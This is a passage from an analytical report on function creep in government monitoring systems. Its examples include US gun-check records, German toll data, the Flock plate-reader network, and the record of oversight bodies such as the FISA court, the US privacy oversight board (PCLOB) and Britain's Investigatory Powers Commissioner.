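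The FBI first kept records of approved gun buyers for up to six months to audit its background check system. The National Rifle Association, the main gun owners' lobby, sued and lost in 2000. The NRA (2001) still wanted the records destroyed immediately, and quoted the dissenting judge, David Sentelle, who called the log an "unauthorized power grab". The government cut the period to 90 days in 2001, but let the FBI give extracts to the ATF, the federal firearms bureau, for inspecting dealers (Department of Justice's *National Instant Criminal Background Check System*). In 2004 Congress required the FBI to destroy approved buyers' details within 24 hours (Department of Justice).

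Law enforcement had good reasons to want the records kept longer. GAO (2002) found that in six months under the 90-day rule, the FBI used old records to start 235 attempts to recover guns from people whose purchases it should not have approved. It could not have started 228 of them if it had destroyed the records the next day. Giffords' *Retention of Sales Background Check Records*, a policy summary from a gun-control group, adds that patterns in the records could help investigators find corrupt dealers.

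The pressure was greatest after the attacks of September 2001, when the FBI wanted to check whether terrorism suspects had bought guns. The records still existed, but the Justice Department decided the law did not allow this use. The same department was interpreting its surveillance powers very broadly elsewhere, so the legal text alone probably does not explain its restraint. Gun owners also had a powerful lobby and a sympathetic attorney general, John Ashcroft.

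Deletion also has exceptions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) let the FBI keep records of refused sales for ten years and most records of unfinished checks for up to 90 days. The FBI fails to finish hundreds of thousands of checks a year, and a dealer can usually complete the sale after three business days without an answer. Giffords' *Promulgate a regulation requiring maintenance of all incomplete background check records* (2020) proposed keeping records of unfinished checks until the FBI reaches a decision.

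The dispute over a registry now concerns the sales records that dealers must send to the ATF when they close down. The ATF has scanned hundreds of millions of these records, and gun-rights groups say the collection is effectively a registry. The ATF uses the scans to trace guns found at crime scenes and says its staff cannot search them by a buyer's name. In 2016 federal auditors found that two of the four ATF databases they reviewed had not always complied with a ban on centralising dealers' records. The government has largely kept deleting records of approved checks, but this does not prevent it from holding purchase records collected another way.

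### Germany's lorry toll

Germany began charging heavy lorries by the kilometre on its motorways in January 2005. A satellite unit in the cab records the route, and cameras on roadside gantries photograph passing vehicles to catch drivers who have not paid. The system must quickly delete pictures of vehicles that owe no toll.

The toll law bars any use of this data outside the toll system. After thieves took a container lorry, a court in Gummersbach nevertheless ordered the seizure of toll data. It read the ban as if it allowed exceptions for criminal investigations. Parliament then tightened the law at the suggestion of the federal data-protection commissioner (Bundestag research service). The law now rules out handing over, using or seizing the data under any other law. The rule protecting Luca's restaurant records did not mention seizure, which may help explain why prosecutors found it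 easier to read exceptions into that rule.

Politicians have tried repeatedly to open the toll data to police. When one interior minister announced a bill to do so, the civil-liberties group Humanistische Union replied in *Bundesregierung will den gläsernen Autofahrer* that parliament had approved the toll only on condition that the data served no other purpose. The murder of an 18-year-old schoolgirl brought further calls for access, which the group recounts in *Big Brother auf der Autobahn darf nicht Realität werden*.

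State justice ministers argued about it again in June 2017, weeks after Austrian toll records had helped police identify a lorry driver who had killed a jogger near Freiburg. Herbert Mertin, the minister in Rhineland-Palatinate, objected that the authorities had sworn to use the data only for billing (FDP's *Mautdaten* (2017)). The Austrian case shows that the German rule can deny police useful evidence in a serious investigation.

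Federal police also found a substitute for the toll data. To find a lorry driver who was shooting at other vehicles, they set up their own number-plate readers beside motorways, and they caught him in 2013. The readers recorded car drivers too, so protecting the toll data did not keep other drivers out of a police database.

The toll itself began with lorries of at least 12 tonnes on motorways, then expanded to all federal highways in 2018 and to most goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes in 2024. A 2021 bill in the Bundestag clarified the use of toll data for statistics and as evidence against people who had not paid. These changes stayed close to the toll's original purpose of charging for roads.

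### From nuclear tests to tsunamis

The test-ban network shows that a new purpose is not necessarily bad. States negotiated a treaty banning all nuclear explosions in 1996. It has never entered into force, but its preparatory commission has built most of a planned network of more than 300 stations and laboratories. The network detects vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and atmosphere, and radioactive particles.

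Stations that can detect underground explosions can also detect earthquakes. After the Indian Ocean tsunami killed more than 200,000 people in December 2004, the commission began sharing data with tsunami-warning centres, first as a trial and then under formal agreements. This added users and a purpose, so it was an expansion on two of the six dimensions. The commission made the change openly and with the member states' approval, and the warning centres had no reason to use the data against anyone.

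States can still worry about what the stations reveal. In August 2019, several Russian radiation-monitoring stations stopped sending data after a deadly explosion at a missile-testing site in Russia. The test-ban organisation could not force Russia to resume transmission. Giving the host country control can limit misuse by others, but it can also let the host interrupt monitoring when others most want the data.

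### Which restraints made the difference?

The evidence for deletion is the most direct, because GAO could count the gun recoveries that the FBI would lose if records were deleted. No later court or minister can reopen a record that no longer exists. But organised gun owners fought for the deletion rule and would resist its repeal, and in 2001 the FBI did not use records it still had. Deletion and political pressure probably both mattered, and we can't tell from the gun case which mattered more.

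A statutory bar is less reliable by itself. After an unwelcome court decision, Germany's parliament strengthened the bar on other uses of its toll data, and ministers who wanted to remove it had to ask publicly for a change. In the United States, Congress took only months to remove the census bar during a war. The German bar has faced demands for data after individual murders, which are a much weaker test.

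The contrast between the IAEA and UNSCOM is evidence that shared control helps prevent misuse. An inspected state can reject an IAEA inspector, and rival governments sit on the agency's board, whereas Iraq had to accept a system that depended heavily on American technology. But the two also differed in how much their access could reveal about an enemy's army. If Coe and Vaynman are right that rivals agree to inspections mainly where the information is of limited military use, treaty inspections may have kept to their purpose partly because there was less to gain from misusing them. Successful spying would also leave no public trace, so a clean record is weaker evidence here than in the toll case.

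Narrow sensors plausibly explain the rest of the IAEA's record, since a seal on a container of uranium has few other uses. The test-ban network fits this explanation, because its instruments detect earthquakes as readily as bombs and soon acquired a second use. None of these cases isolates the effect of the sensor. Germany's two pandemic apps remain the closest comparison, as one of them could not produce a guest list for the police to request.

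## What makes monitoring systems expand?

For most of the last century, police needed a team of officers to follow one person around the clock, so they did it only in important cases. The cost of wages, not a statute, set this limit, and it weakened once devices could do the officers' work. Cheap technology removes one reason not to put a monitoring system to a new use, although it doesn't determine how people use the system.

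### The price of following someone

*Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance* (Bankston and Soltani, 2014) estimated what US federal agents would spend to track a suspect by different methods. Its scenario was based on *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 Supreme Court case in which police had tracked a man's car by GPS for 28 days.

| Method | Cost for 28 days | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Covert pursuit with five cars | $184,800 | $275.00 |
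| Covert pursuit on foot with five agents | $168,000 | $250.00 |
| Radio beeper and one car | $70,760 | $105.30 |
| Phone tracking, most expensive carrier | $2,800 | $4.17 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $240 | $0.36 |
| Phone tracking, cheapest carrier | $30 | $0.04 |

Labour explains most of the difference in cost between tracking methods. An agent cost about $50 an hour, and a covert team needed about five cars to cover every direction a suspect might take. A beeper, which sends out a short-range radio signal, cut the team to two agents, but they had to stay on duty for as long as the tracking lasted. With GPS, two agents spent an hour fitting the device and another hour removing it, and the service cost about $40 a month. The total was $240 whether they tracked the car for a day or four weeks, so they saved nothing by stopping early.

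The phone companies' fees date from 2009, and the estimates leave out the cost of buying equipment and analysing the results. Leaving out equipment makes sense for function creep, because whoever adds a new use to an existing system has usually paid for the equipment already. Leaving out analysis matters more, because people still have to look at the data. The number of currency reports that US police never open shows that the time for this remains limited.

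Bankston and Soltani argue that high costs had protected privacy much as a legal right would. Justice Samuel Alito made a similar point in *Jones*, writing that the greatest protections of privacy had once been "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Bankston and Soltani proposed that courts treat a new tracking method as a search under the Fourth Amendment if it costs a tenth as much as the old one, or less. GPS tracking would count as a search because it costs far less than a tenth as much as tracking with a beeper. Beeper tracking would not, because it costs more than a tenth as much as following someone with a team of cars. They admit that the tenfold line is somewhat arbitrary, and a critic could say it punishes police for being efficient. The Supreme Court has not adopted the test, although in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), which restricted police access to past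 phone locations, the majority remarked on how cheap such tracking had become.

### Why the second use costs less than the first

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), the legal scholar Eugene Volokh explains how low costs can change the result of a vote without changing anyone's principles. He defines a slippery slope as any case where adopting one policy makes it materially more likely that others will adopt a second policy that you oppose.

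He imagines a vote on street cameras in which 20% of voters oppose them altogether. Another 20% want cameras only if the police soon wipe the recordings and don't use face recognition. The remaining 60% want face recognition and a permanent archive. Three in ten of those who like either plan think it costs too much.

The full system would get 42% of the vote and fail. Basic cameras would get 56% and pass, because supporters of the full system would also vote for them. Once the city had bought the cameras, the objection to their cost would disappear and the full system would get 60%, so voters who wanted only basic cameras would have helped create a system they oppose. The full system would still pass if the upgrade itself cost something, as long as fewer than one in six of its supporters objected to the price.

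Volokh invented these numbers, and he admits that it is very hard to prove in real cases that the first policy caused the second. The Social Security number is a plausible example. The US government introduced it with assurances that it would not become a national identity number, but agencies found many other uses for it once the system existed. The same economic logic applies to the FBI's searches of section 702 data, because another search costs very little once the messages are stored.

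A first step can make expansion less risky as well as less expensive, because officials learn how to run a system by running a small version of it. A register can also lower a legal barrier. Police in the United States cannot search every home for guns, but if a state registered guns and later banned them, a judge might accept the register as grounds for searching the owners' homes.

### How a first step changes opinion

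A law can also make people more willing to accept the next one. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a Volokh Conspiracy post serialising his own article, Volokh describes how people may infer from a law's existence that the reasons for it are sound, then accept other proposals based on the same reasons. A second instalment, *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects*, adds that the range of options shifts. A total handgun ban looks extreme when the law bans no handguns, but more moderate once small, cheap handguns are illegal and some people want to ban all firearms.

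Sweden's 1973 surveillance law may have had this effect in 2007, but the 34-year gap suggests the effect is weak when politicians don't want to take the next step.

The need to enforce a rule can also lead to further measures. In *Enforcement Need Slippery Slopes* (2022), Volokh considers people who would prefer to keep marijuana legal but might support harsh enforcement once it was banned. Similarly, the rule requiring banks to report cash transactions over $10,000 led Congress to create the crime of structuring, which means splitting up transactions to avoid the report.

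A first step can also provoke resistance. Volokh suggests that gun registration might energise gun owners and make further controls less likely. American gun owners have fought over how long the FBI keeps background-check records because they fear a registry. Volokh points out that people with such fears may reject a useful policy because they don't trust others to stop there.

### Blame, vague wording and new missions

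Officials often have more reason to fear missing a threat than collecting too much data. A missed attack has known victims, and an inquiry may find that an agency already held a vital clue, whereas people whose records are stored but never read seldom learn of it. In 2004 the 9/11 Commission criticised agencies for failing to share information and urged them to replace a "need to know" culture with a "need to share" one.

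There is less evidence that blame affects individual careers this way. James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate in March 2013 that the NSA did not wittingly collect data on millions of Americans. The Snowden leaks soon proved him wrong, and he stayed in office until 2017. But George Tenet, who ran the CIA at the time of the September 11 attacks, also kept his job for almost three more years. Fear of blame did not always lead the government to expand monitoring either. Weeks after the attacks, the Justice Department refused to let the FBI check its gun records for terrorism suspects.

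Vague wording makes it easier for this fear to expand a system. London's police chiefs decided for themselves when searches without suspicion were "expedient", and government lawyers persuaded a secret court that nearly all phone records were "relevant". In both cases, the people who applied the word wanted the power it gave them. A threshold fixed in dollars can also widen a system without anyone reinterpreting it, because inflation lowers the threshold's real value.

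Agencies also use their existing data for new missions. FinCEN's bank reports probably made it an obvious choice when the US government turned its attention to undocumented workers, and the Shin Bet's phone location data probably made it one when Israel was responding to covid.

### Do emergency powers recede?

Many of the expansions described so far followed a crisis. The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government power in the United States works like a ratchet. It grows during a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but not to its earlier level, because officials and interest groups defend their new positions and the public gets used to a larger role for the state. Higgs wrote mainly about power over the economy, but critics of surveillance often make the same argument.

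In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule rejected the ratchet theory, which holds that each emergency permanently reduces civil liberties. If that were true, they reasoned, Americans should have had far fewer civil liberties at the end of the twentieth century than at its start, but they had more. They also doubted that anyone had shown why emergency measures should outlast their usefulness. A measure may survive because people have found that it works.

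The record of monitoring systems partly supports each side. Congress restored census confidentiality after the Second World War, Singapore deleted its contact-tracing data, and section 215 lapsed in 2020. But secret searches under section 213 became far more common after 2001, mostly in drug cases. Britain's section 44 fits Higgs's account better than it first appears to, because Parliament replaced it with a narrower power instead of returning to ordinary stop and search.

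Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, since a country can become freer overall while one monitoring system keeps its wartime powers. The cases also suggest that a power is more likely to last if officials find an everyday use for it. Drug investigators had a continuing use for secret searches, while contact tracers had little use for TraceTogether once Singapore stopped tracing. This pattern comes from a few well-known cases and has not been tested as a general rule.

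### How number-plate readers became a national network

No single crisis explains the spread of automated number-plate readers across the United States. Each device photographs passing vehicles and records the plate, time and place. Combined records from linked readers can show where a car has been over days or weeks. The technology originated in Britain in the mid-1970s to aid terrorism investigations, according to Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026).

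The largest American supplier of license plate cameras is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017. By August 2026 it had more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, which scanned plates more than 20 billion times a month (Engadget's *Flock cuts over a quarter of its workforce*). One North Carolina county agreed to pay $219,000 over two years for more than three dozen cameras, or at most about $3,000 per camera per year. At that price and the national average number of scans per camera, each scan would cost well under a cent. A scan reveals much less than an officer following a suspect by car would, but it doesn't require the police to choose a suspect first.

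Flock gains from every new kind of customer. It also sells to homeowners' associations, hospitals, universities and shops, according to The New Republic's *They Voted to Get Rid of Flock Cameras*. The search for customers led to a new use of surveillance footage in Dunwoody, near Atlanta, where Flock's sales staff viewed private cameras at a Jewish community centre, including some in a children's gymnastics area, during a demonstration for potential buyers. Flock apologised, and its new contract with the city ended demonstrations there.

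Flock's network also becomes more useful to each police force as others join, because a small town that buys a few cameras can search data from thousands of others. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What to know about Flock Safety* (2026) attributes the company's rapid growth partly to nationwide searches. Dunwoody was sharing its data with more than 1,800 agencies, although fewer than 500 shared theirs in return. The city later drastically cut the number of agencies it shared with. According to de Boer's *Only a Third of Flock’s Surveillance Cameras Appear in Public Agency Records*, the median agency among those that publish such details shares with 217 organisations.

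### Who searched the network

The immigration crackdown that began in 2025 made many cities look more closely at who was using their license plate data. NPR's *Some cities are ditching license plate readers over immigration surveillance concerns* (2026) reports that many city officials discovered they had shared data more widely than they thought, and that federal agencies, including the Border Patrol, had searched it. Flock says that each customer alone decides whether and with whom to share. Both accounts can be true if officials did not understand the settings they had chosen.

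Flock paused its pilot programmes with federal agencies in 2025, but federal agents could still ask local police to run searches on their behalf. The network records the stated purpose of each search and the agency that ran it, so these searches may appear under the local force's name. This makes it hard to count the searches made for immigration enforcement.

Logs from North Carolina show how far access had spread. A lawyer who campaigns against the cameras obtained records of nearly 3.9 million searches that 3,904 agencies ran between March and May 2026. About 90% of the searches came from outside the state, including more than 306,000 by Houston's police. An officer in Texas who searches the whole network may have no interest in North Carolina, so the figures are better evidence of how many people could reach the state's data than of how many wanted it. But the purpose listed for more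 than 341,000 searches, about 9%, was traffic infractions, a use that The New Republic says North Carolina expressly forbids.

Most cities bought the cameras to solve local crimes. Sharing access first added new users, who then brought their own purposes. A Texas sheriff's deputy, for example, searched 83,000 cameras for a woman who had reportedly had an abortion. Officers have also used the network to stalk former partners, but that is misuse rather than function creep, because no police force had accepted it as a purpose.

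State law can limit this spread. As of September 2026, 27 states had statutes on license plate readers, and California bars its agencies from sharing the data with federal or out-of-state bodies, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras And Their Contracts Can (And Do) Have State-Specific Provisions*.

### What the cities' withdrawal changed

By February 2026, at least 30 localities had switched off their Flock cameras or cancelled their contracts since the start of 2025, including Flagstaff, Arizona; Cambridge, Massachusetts; Eugene, Oregon; and Santa Cruz, California. Los Angeles police let their contract lapse in July over data privacy (Washenko 2026, *Los Angeles law enforcement will stop using Flock cameras*). By December, the civil-rights group Secure Justice counted about 300 local and state governments that had cancelled or declined to renew that year. The methods behind the two counts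 may differ, so comparing them doesn't give an exact rate of growth.

Opposition came from both parties. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, ordered the cameras off state highways because their use had gone beyond toll collection, according to UA.News' *Flock to cut 28% of staff amid US surveillance criticism*, which relays other outlets' reporting.

The business incentives that had helped the network grow now worked against it. In August Flock cut its default storage period for new police customers from 30 days to seven, and said that by the end of the year it would make all agencies enter a case code for every search. In December it announced it would lay off 28% of its staff, citing slower growth. Still, 300 governments is a small number next to 6,000 communities, and most of the network remains.

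Cities that leave Flock do not always give up license plate readers. Bloomington, Indiana, feared that outside police would use its data for immigration and abortion cases (Sandweiss, 2026, *City of Bloomington won’t renew contract with surveillance company Flock*). After the city decided not to renew its contract, its police looked at other brands outside the Flock network (Hren, 2026, *Bloomington's Flock contract ends this weekend*). Sierra Vista, Arizona, also sought another supplier (Ramanjulu, *Sierra Vista ends contract with Flock*). These cities objected more to data sharing than to the cameras, but a new supplier could later build its own network.

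Plate readers can also spread without a network of this kind. Danish police first used them at the border, mainly against terrorism and organised crime. The police then increased the number of fixed cameras from 24 to 160 and mobile ones from 48 to 171, and extended the storage period from 24 hours to 30 days, according to research by Gabriel Pereira and Christoph Raetzsch quoted in Independent Institute's *Something is Rotten in the State of Denmark*.

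### When the partners don't line up

Denmark's DNA database shows that one agency can widen a system much more easily than many agencies can together. Bøge and Lauritsen argue that surveillance spreads only when people take up a technology and get the necessary laws, equipment and partners in place, not under its own momentum. The Bornholm police did this without needing parliament's agreement.

Linking DNA databases across the European Union was much harder. By 2004 Danish police regularly exchanged DNA profiles with other EU forces, and the Danish database held perhaps 200 profiles from unsolved crimes abroad. The EU plan would automate these exchanges, so that a police force could submit a profile to another country's database and learn within 15 minutes whether it matched.

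Some governments lacked a parliamentary majority, and some countries had no DNA database to connect. National profiles were incompatible because they used different sets of genetic markers that only partly overlapped. Comparing people on fewer markers makes a chance match more likely, and a larger network requires many more comparisons. Suppose two unrelated people have a one in 100 million chance of matching on the markers that two countries share. Comparing 10,000 crime-scene profiles with a million people would take 10 billion comparisons and produce about 100 false matches.

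Geneticists eventually agreed on a larger common set of markers. Bøge and Lauritsen attribute the delay mainly to the slow and expensive replacement of home-grown software. In 2017 the network worked for core countries such as Germany, but Denmark was still not fully connected.

Political disagreement therefore explains only part of the delay. None of these obstacles was designed to limit surveillance. They gave opponents time but no lasting protection, because engineers could fix the software and governments could try again. In 2024 the EU adopted a law that extends the automated exchanges to facial images.

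## How well do oversight bodies stop expansion?

Oversight bodies are the courts, commissioners, boards, inspectors and committees whose job is to check how a monitoring power is used. They are supposed to keep a monitoring system to its purpose, unlike the incompatible software that slowed Europe's DNA network by accident.

An oversight body can respond to a new use in four ways. It can prevent the use from starting, detect a use that has already started, reverse the expansion by ending the use and ideally having the data deleted, or legalise the use so that it continues under a new rule. Legalisation may bring real safeguards, but the system still has more uses than it did before. Prevention is the hardest to measure, because an agency that expects a refusal may never ask for permission.

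### Courts that approve surveillance

Between 1979 and 2012 the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court received about 34,000 applications for surveillance and refused around a dozen. This high approval rate is weak evidence for critics' charge that the court is a rubber stamp, because government lawyers discuss drafts with the court's staff, then rewrite or withdraw the weak ones. Judge Reggie Walton, the court's presiding judge, told the Senate in 2013 that about 24% of applications over three months had changed substantially after the court raised questions. In 2017 the court received 1,614 applications, modified 391, and refused 50 in part and 26 completely.

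These figures don't show whether the judges asked the right questions, and neither does British magistrates' 5% rejection rate for council applications. In 2006, the surveillance court approved the bulk collection of phone records after hearing only from the government, which is better evidence of its weakness.

The court has also forced the NSA to cut back its surveillance substantially. Under section 702, the NSA used to collect messages that merely mentioned a target's email address, as well as those the target sent or received. This "about" collection took messages from internet cables and could pick up exchanges entirely between Americans. In 2011 the court found part of the cable collection unconstitutional and let it continue under tighter rules, including a ban on searching that data for Americans.

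In October 2016 the government admitted that NSA analysts had broken the ban far more often than it had told the court. Judge Rosemary Collyer criticised the agency's "lack of candor" and delayed approving the yearly certifications until the government dealt with the problem. In spring 2017 the NSA stopped "about" collection and said it would delete most of what it had already collected from the cables. Congress made the practice hard to restart in 2018 and banned it in 2024.

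The court could reverse this expansion because the programme needed its approval every year, but it learned of the violations only when the government reported them. The 2017 ruling also legalised another expansion by letting the NSA search the remaining cable data for information about Americans, on the ground that the riskiest messages would no longer be in it.

### A board that could only advise

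The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can read classified files and publish recommendations, but it cannot stop a programme. In a January 2014 report, the board concluded by three votes to two that the bulk phone records programme had no adequate legal basis and should end. It had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation.

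That finding weakened the main argument for the programme, and the appeals court cited the report when it ruled against bulk collection in 2015. The board's influence is hard to isolate, though. A review group appointed by President Obama had already recommended that the government stop storing the records, and Obama announced changes six days before the board published its report. Congress did not follow the board's 2023 advice to require court approval for searches of section 702 data for information about Americans.

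In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the board's three Democratic members, which left it with one member, two short of a quorum. Two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, received emails on 21 January asking them to resign within two days (JURIST, *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired*, 2025). They refused, lost their posts and sued. The third, Sharon Bradford Franklin, did not join the lawsuit (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025).

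Walton, by then a senior judge on the federal trial court in Washington, ruled in May 2025 that the removals were unlawful. That summer the D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended his order while the government appealed. The appeal was then on hold pending a Supreme Court decision on whether the president could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission, according to a case summary by Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025), *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*.

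In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that he could. Mountain Media News' *High court issues split decisions on Trump's control of executive board members* quotes the majority's reasoning that the commission makes binding rules, investigates businesses and enforces the law, so the president must control it. But the court left open a possible exception for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026).

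The privacy board may fit that exception because it only reviews and advises. A lawyer for LeBlanc and Felten also argued that Congress showed it wanted the board to be independent by moving it out of the president's executive office (Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump*). The appeals court heard the case in November 2026. If the members win on the exception, an American watchdog outside the courts may be able to be independent of the president only if it lacks the power to stop a programme.

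The board's staff have continued some work, including a report published in 2025 on the FBI's use of openly available information. But the board itself could not issue new recommendations on section 702 while Congress was debating whether to renew it.

### Britain's commissioner

Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, has much more direct power. He and his fellow judges must approve the most intrusive warrants after a minister has done so, and his staff inspect the agencies' records. His office, IPCO, reports that in 2024 it authorised more than 300,000 applications and warrants and carried out 393 inspections across about 600 public bodies.

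The intelligence agencies reported 333 errors that year, up from 222 in 2023. This does not necessarily mean that they broke more rules, since error counts can also rise when detection improves. MI5's errors involving bulk personal datasets (large collections of data, mostly about people of no intelligence interest) rose from 43 to 113 after it began checking more carefully why staff had searched them. Most of these errors were typing mistakes.

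The number of serious errors is even harder to interpret. An error counts as serious only if it causes a person significant harm or prejudice. Function creep often affects many people slightly, so it could easily produce no serious errors. The commissioner's office investigated 11 possible cases in 2023 and upheld two, one of them about the seizure of migrants' phones (IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report*). It found none in 2024 and four in 2025 (EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026)). The commissioner informs the person affected only if doing so is in the public interest, and McNamara (2019), in *Serious mistakes in exercising investigatory powers*, asked for more clarity about who finds out when such errors occur.

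Leveson's dispute with MI5 and GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, is more revealing than the totals. Under an official code, agencies should not invite telecoms companies to volunteer communications data under exemptions in data-protection law. In 2023 inspectors found that MI5 had made such arrangements with companies that were telecoms operators in at least part of their business, and GCHQ read the code the same way as MI5. Both agencies argued that customers could expect this sharing because the agencies' powers were set out in statute. Leveson called it "wholly unrealistic" to think that customers would know this from complex legislation, and concluded that both agencies had made an error.

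But he accepted that the rule was unworkable if applied strictly, because an agency often cannot know in advance whether a company obtained its data as a telecoms operator. The government deleted the rule from the new code, which took effect in June 2025, and so legalised the practice that the inspectors had detected.

Leveson was more successful when the Foreign Office refused to show him documents cited in applications for overseas operations. No public body had refused him a document before. He told the new foreign secretary that the refusal was wrong, formally demanded the documents under his legal powers, and received them in September 2024.

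He has had less success with lost equipment. In 2023 his office asked MI5 and GCHQ to review their records of USB sticks and other portable devices, and both found many missing. Three years later, GCHQ still could not account for thousands of them (Martin, 2026, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices*).

The Home Office funds the UK's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees its use of surveillance powers. It cut his budget by about 4% for 2025/26, to £15.3 million, although applications for communications data had risen by almost a third since 2020. The commissioner, Brian Leveson, warned that further cuts could mean fewer or less thorough inspections.

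### Courts that can strike down the law

A constitutional or human-rights court can reject the rules that parliament writes and a commissioner enforces. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the European Court of Justice struck down an EU law that made telecoms companies keep records of everyone's communications and locations for six months to two years. The judges objected that the law covered people with no link to crime, set no clear limits on official access and did not require independent approval for that access.

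Data retention continued after the ruling. Britain passed a replacement law within months. In 2020 the same court let governments order general retention for a limited time in response to a serious threat to national security. In 2024 it let authorities use retained IP addresses, subject to conditions, even against online copyright infringement.

*Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021) came closer to legalising bulk interception than to ending it. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's old system for intercepting communications in bulk had violated the right to privacy, because ministers approved warrants without independent authorisation and the controls on search terms were too weak. But the court accepted bulk interception in principle, provided safeguards applied at every stage. Britain had already replaced the law with one that required a judge's approval, so the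 ruling did not force it to stop intercepting in bulk.

Germany's Constitutional Court has dealt more directly with function creep. In 2016 it ruled on a law that gave the federal criminal police strong surveillance powers against terrorism. Its test for reusing the data, known as hypothetical re-collection, is whether the constitution would allow the police to collect the data again for the new purpose by similarly intrusive means.

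Police may use a phone tap recording to investigate a different crime only if that crime is serious enough to justify a phone tap. If they tap a suspected bomber's phone and overhear two men discussing other crimes, they may use a description of a kidnapping but not one of shoplifting. The recording must also provide a specific lead. The police usually need less evidence than they would for a new tap, but not if the data came from bugging a home or hacking a computer. These requirements do not apply when the same agency uses the data for the same task to protect the same interests.

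The rule prevents an agency from collecting data under a strict standard and then reusing it under a lax one. Under a similar test in the section 702 dispute, the FBI would have to show that it could have justified intercepting an American's messages in the first place. Reformers want a warrant requirement for much the same purpose, although a US warrant would usually require more evidence.

The German parliament wrote the test into law in 2017. In 2023 the court used similar reasoning to reject state laws on software that searches and combines police databases, and in 2024 it struck down part of the revised federal police law. The court has repeatedly enforced the rule, but legislators keep testing its limits. Hesse, one of the states that lost in 2023, amended its law and kept its software.

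### What sunset clauses achieve

A legislature can also check a power by making it expire. Section 213 of the PATRIOT Act has no sunset clause, and Congress has hardly changed it since the 2005 amendments. Section 215 of the same act and section 702 of FISA had to be renewed periodically, and Congress added restrictions to both. This suggests that sunset clauses help but doesn't prove it, because the 2013 leaks also involved sections 215 and 702. Renewal can also widen a power, as it did for section 702 in 2024.

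Attaching a renewal to another bill weakens the check, because members can then reject the surveillance only by voting against something else they want. Congress extended section 215 for three months in a temporary spending law in November 2019, and section 702 for four months in the defence bill of December 2023. The plan Baratta described in November 2026 would use the defence bill again, but for a longer renewal.

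Leaders can also win votes for a renewal by attaching an unrelated measure to it. In April 2026 conservative Republicans withheld their votes on a three-year extension until the House speaker added an unrelated measure they wanted, according to Grayer's *FISA* (2026). Others had tried to attach the SAVE Act, a bill on voting rules (Broadband Breakfast, *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears*, 2026). Votes won this way are weak evidence of whether members think the power is justified.

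Procedural rules can have the same effect even when an extension isn't attached to another bill. In April 2026, House leaders used a rule barring amendments to prevent another vote on a warrant requirement. After their bills for longer extensions failed, the House passed a ten-day extension shortly after 2 a.m. (Newsmax's *Trump Signs 10-Day FISA Fix After House GOP Revolt* (2026)).

Legislators also need to know how officials have used a power. The FBI told a court that it had 39,650 pages of possibly relevant records on breaches of the section 702 safeguards, but it had not released any by the time the law lapsed in June 2026. It planned to release the first 128 pages that August, according to Tuccille's *Congress Should Be in No Rush To Renew FISA's Section 702*.

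Letting a surveillance power expire may change little, as collection under section 702 continued after the law lapsed. In *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed*, Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel, said the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk". Tuccille notes that the government can also spy on people abroad under a presidential order from the 1980s, which has no expiry date. The lapse also covered rules that require court orders for targeting Americans overseas, so a sunset clause can remove safeguards along with powers.

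### What the successes had in common

Four features could plausibly help an oversight body: access to logs, power to stop a use, publication of its findings and independence from the agencies it oversees. No case had all four in full.

| Case | Access to records | Power to stop the use | Publication | Independence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "About" collection, 2017 | Relied on the government's own reports | Yes | After the decision | Judges with life tenure | Ended, then banned |
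| US phone records, 2014 | Classified files | No | Yes | Strong at the time | Congress banned bulk collection in 2015 |
| MI5 and GCHQ data requests | Inspections | No prior approval needed | Yes | Judge, funded by the Home Office | Government deleted the rule |
| German police law, 2016 | The law itself was public | Yes | Yes | Constitutional judges | Parliament rewrote the law |
| Data bought by intelligence agencies | Often incomplete | No | Mostly barred | Varies by country | Purchases continue |

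The last row draws on *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a survey of intelligence overseers in eleven democracies by the European think tank Interface. Agencies can buy phone locations and other personal data gathered by advertising companies, and interception rules often don't cover these purchases. Overseers in only one country said they were told about new contracts, and none could block a contract. None had audited transfers of the data to partner agencies.

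Norway's oversight committee was independent enough to publicly call the intelligence service's data purchases unlawful, but it had no power to stop them. The defence ministry responded to repeated criticism by saying that it now applied the rules for openly available information to the purchases.

In these cases, reversing an expansion depended most clearly on an oversight body's power to withhold approval or strike down a law. Publication can partly substitute for that power when a legislature is willing to act, as it was on phone records. Access to logs helps with detection, but only if the logs are complete. The surveillance court's unpublished opinion of March 2026 reportedly concerns searches that officials never logged.

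### Did leaks do the work?

Another explanation, suggested by the phone-records case, is that oversight bodies act only after a leak or scandal. The surveillance court kept renewing the bulk programme in secret for seven years. The privacy board, the appeals court and Congress all turned against it after Edward Snowden exposed it. The board had little chance to act sooner, because its first full-time chairman took office in May 2013, just before the leaks. The *Big Brother Watch* case also began after Snowden's disclosures. Interface credits those disclosures and court rulings with many of the surveillance reforms of the past fifteen years.

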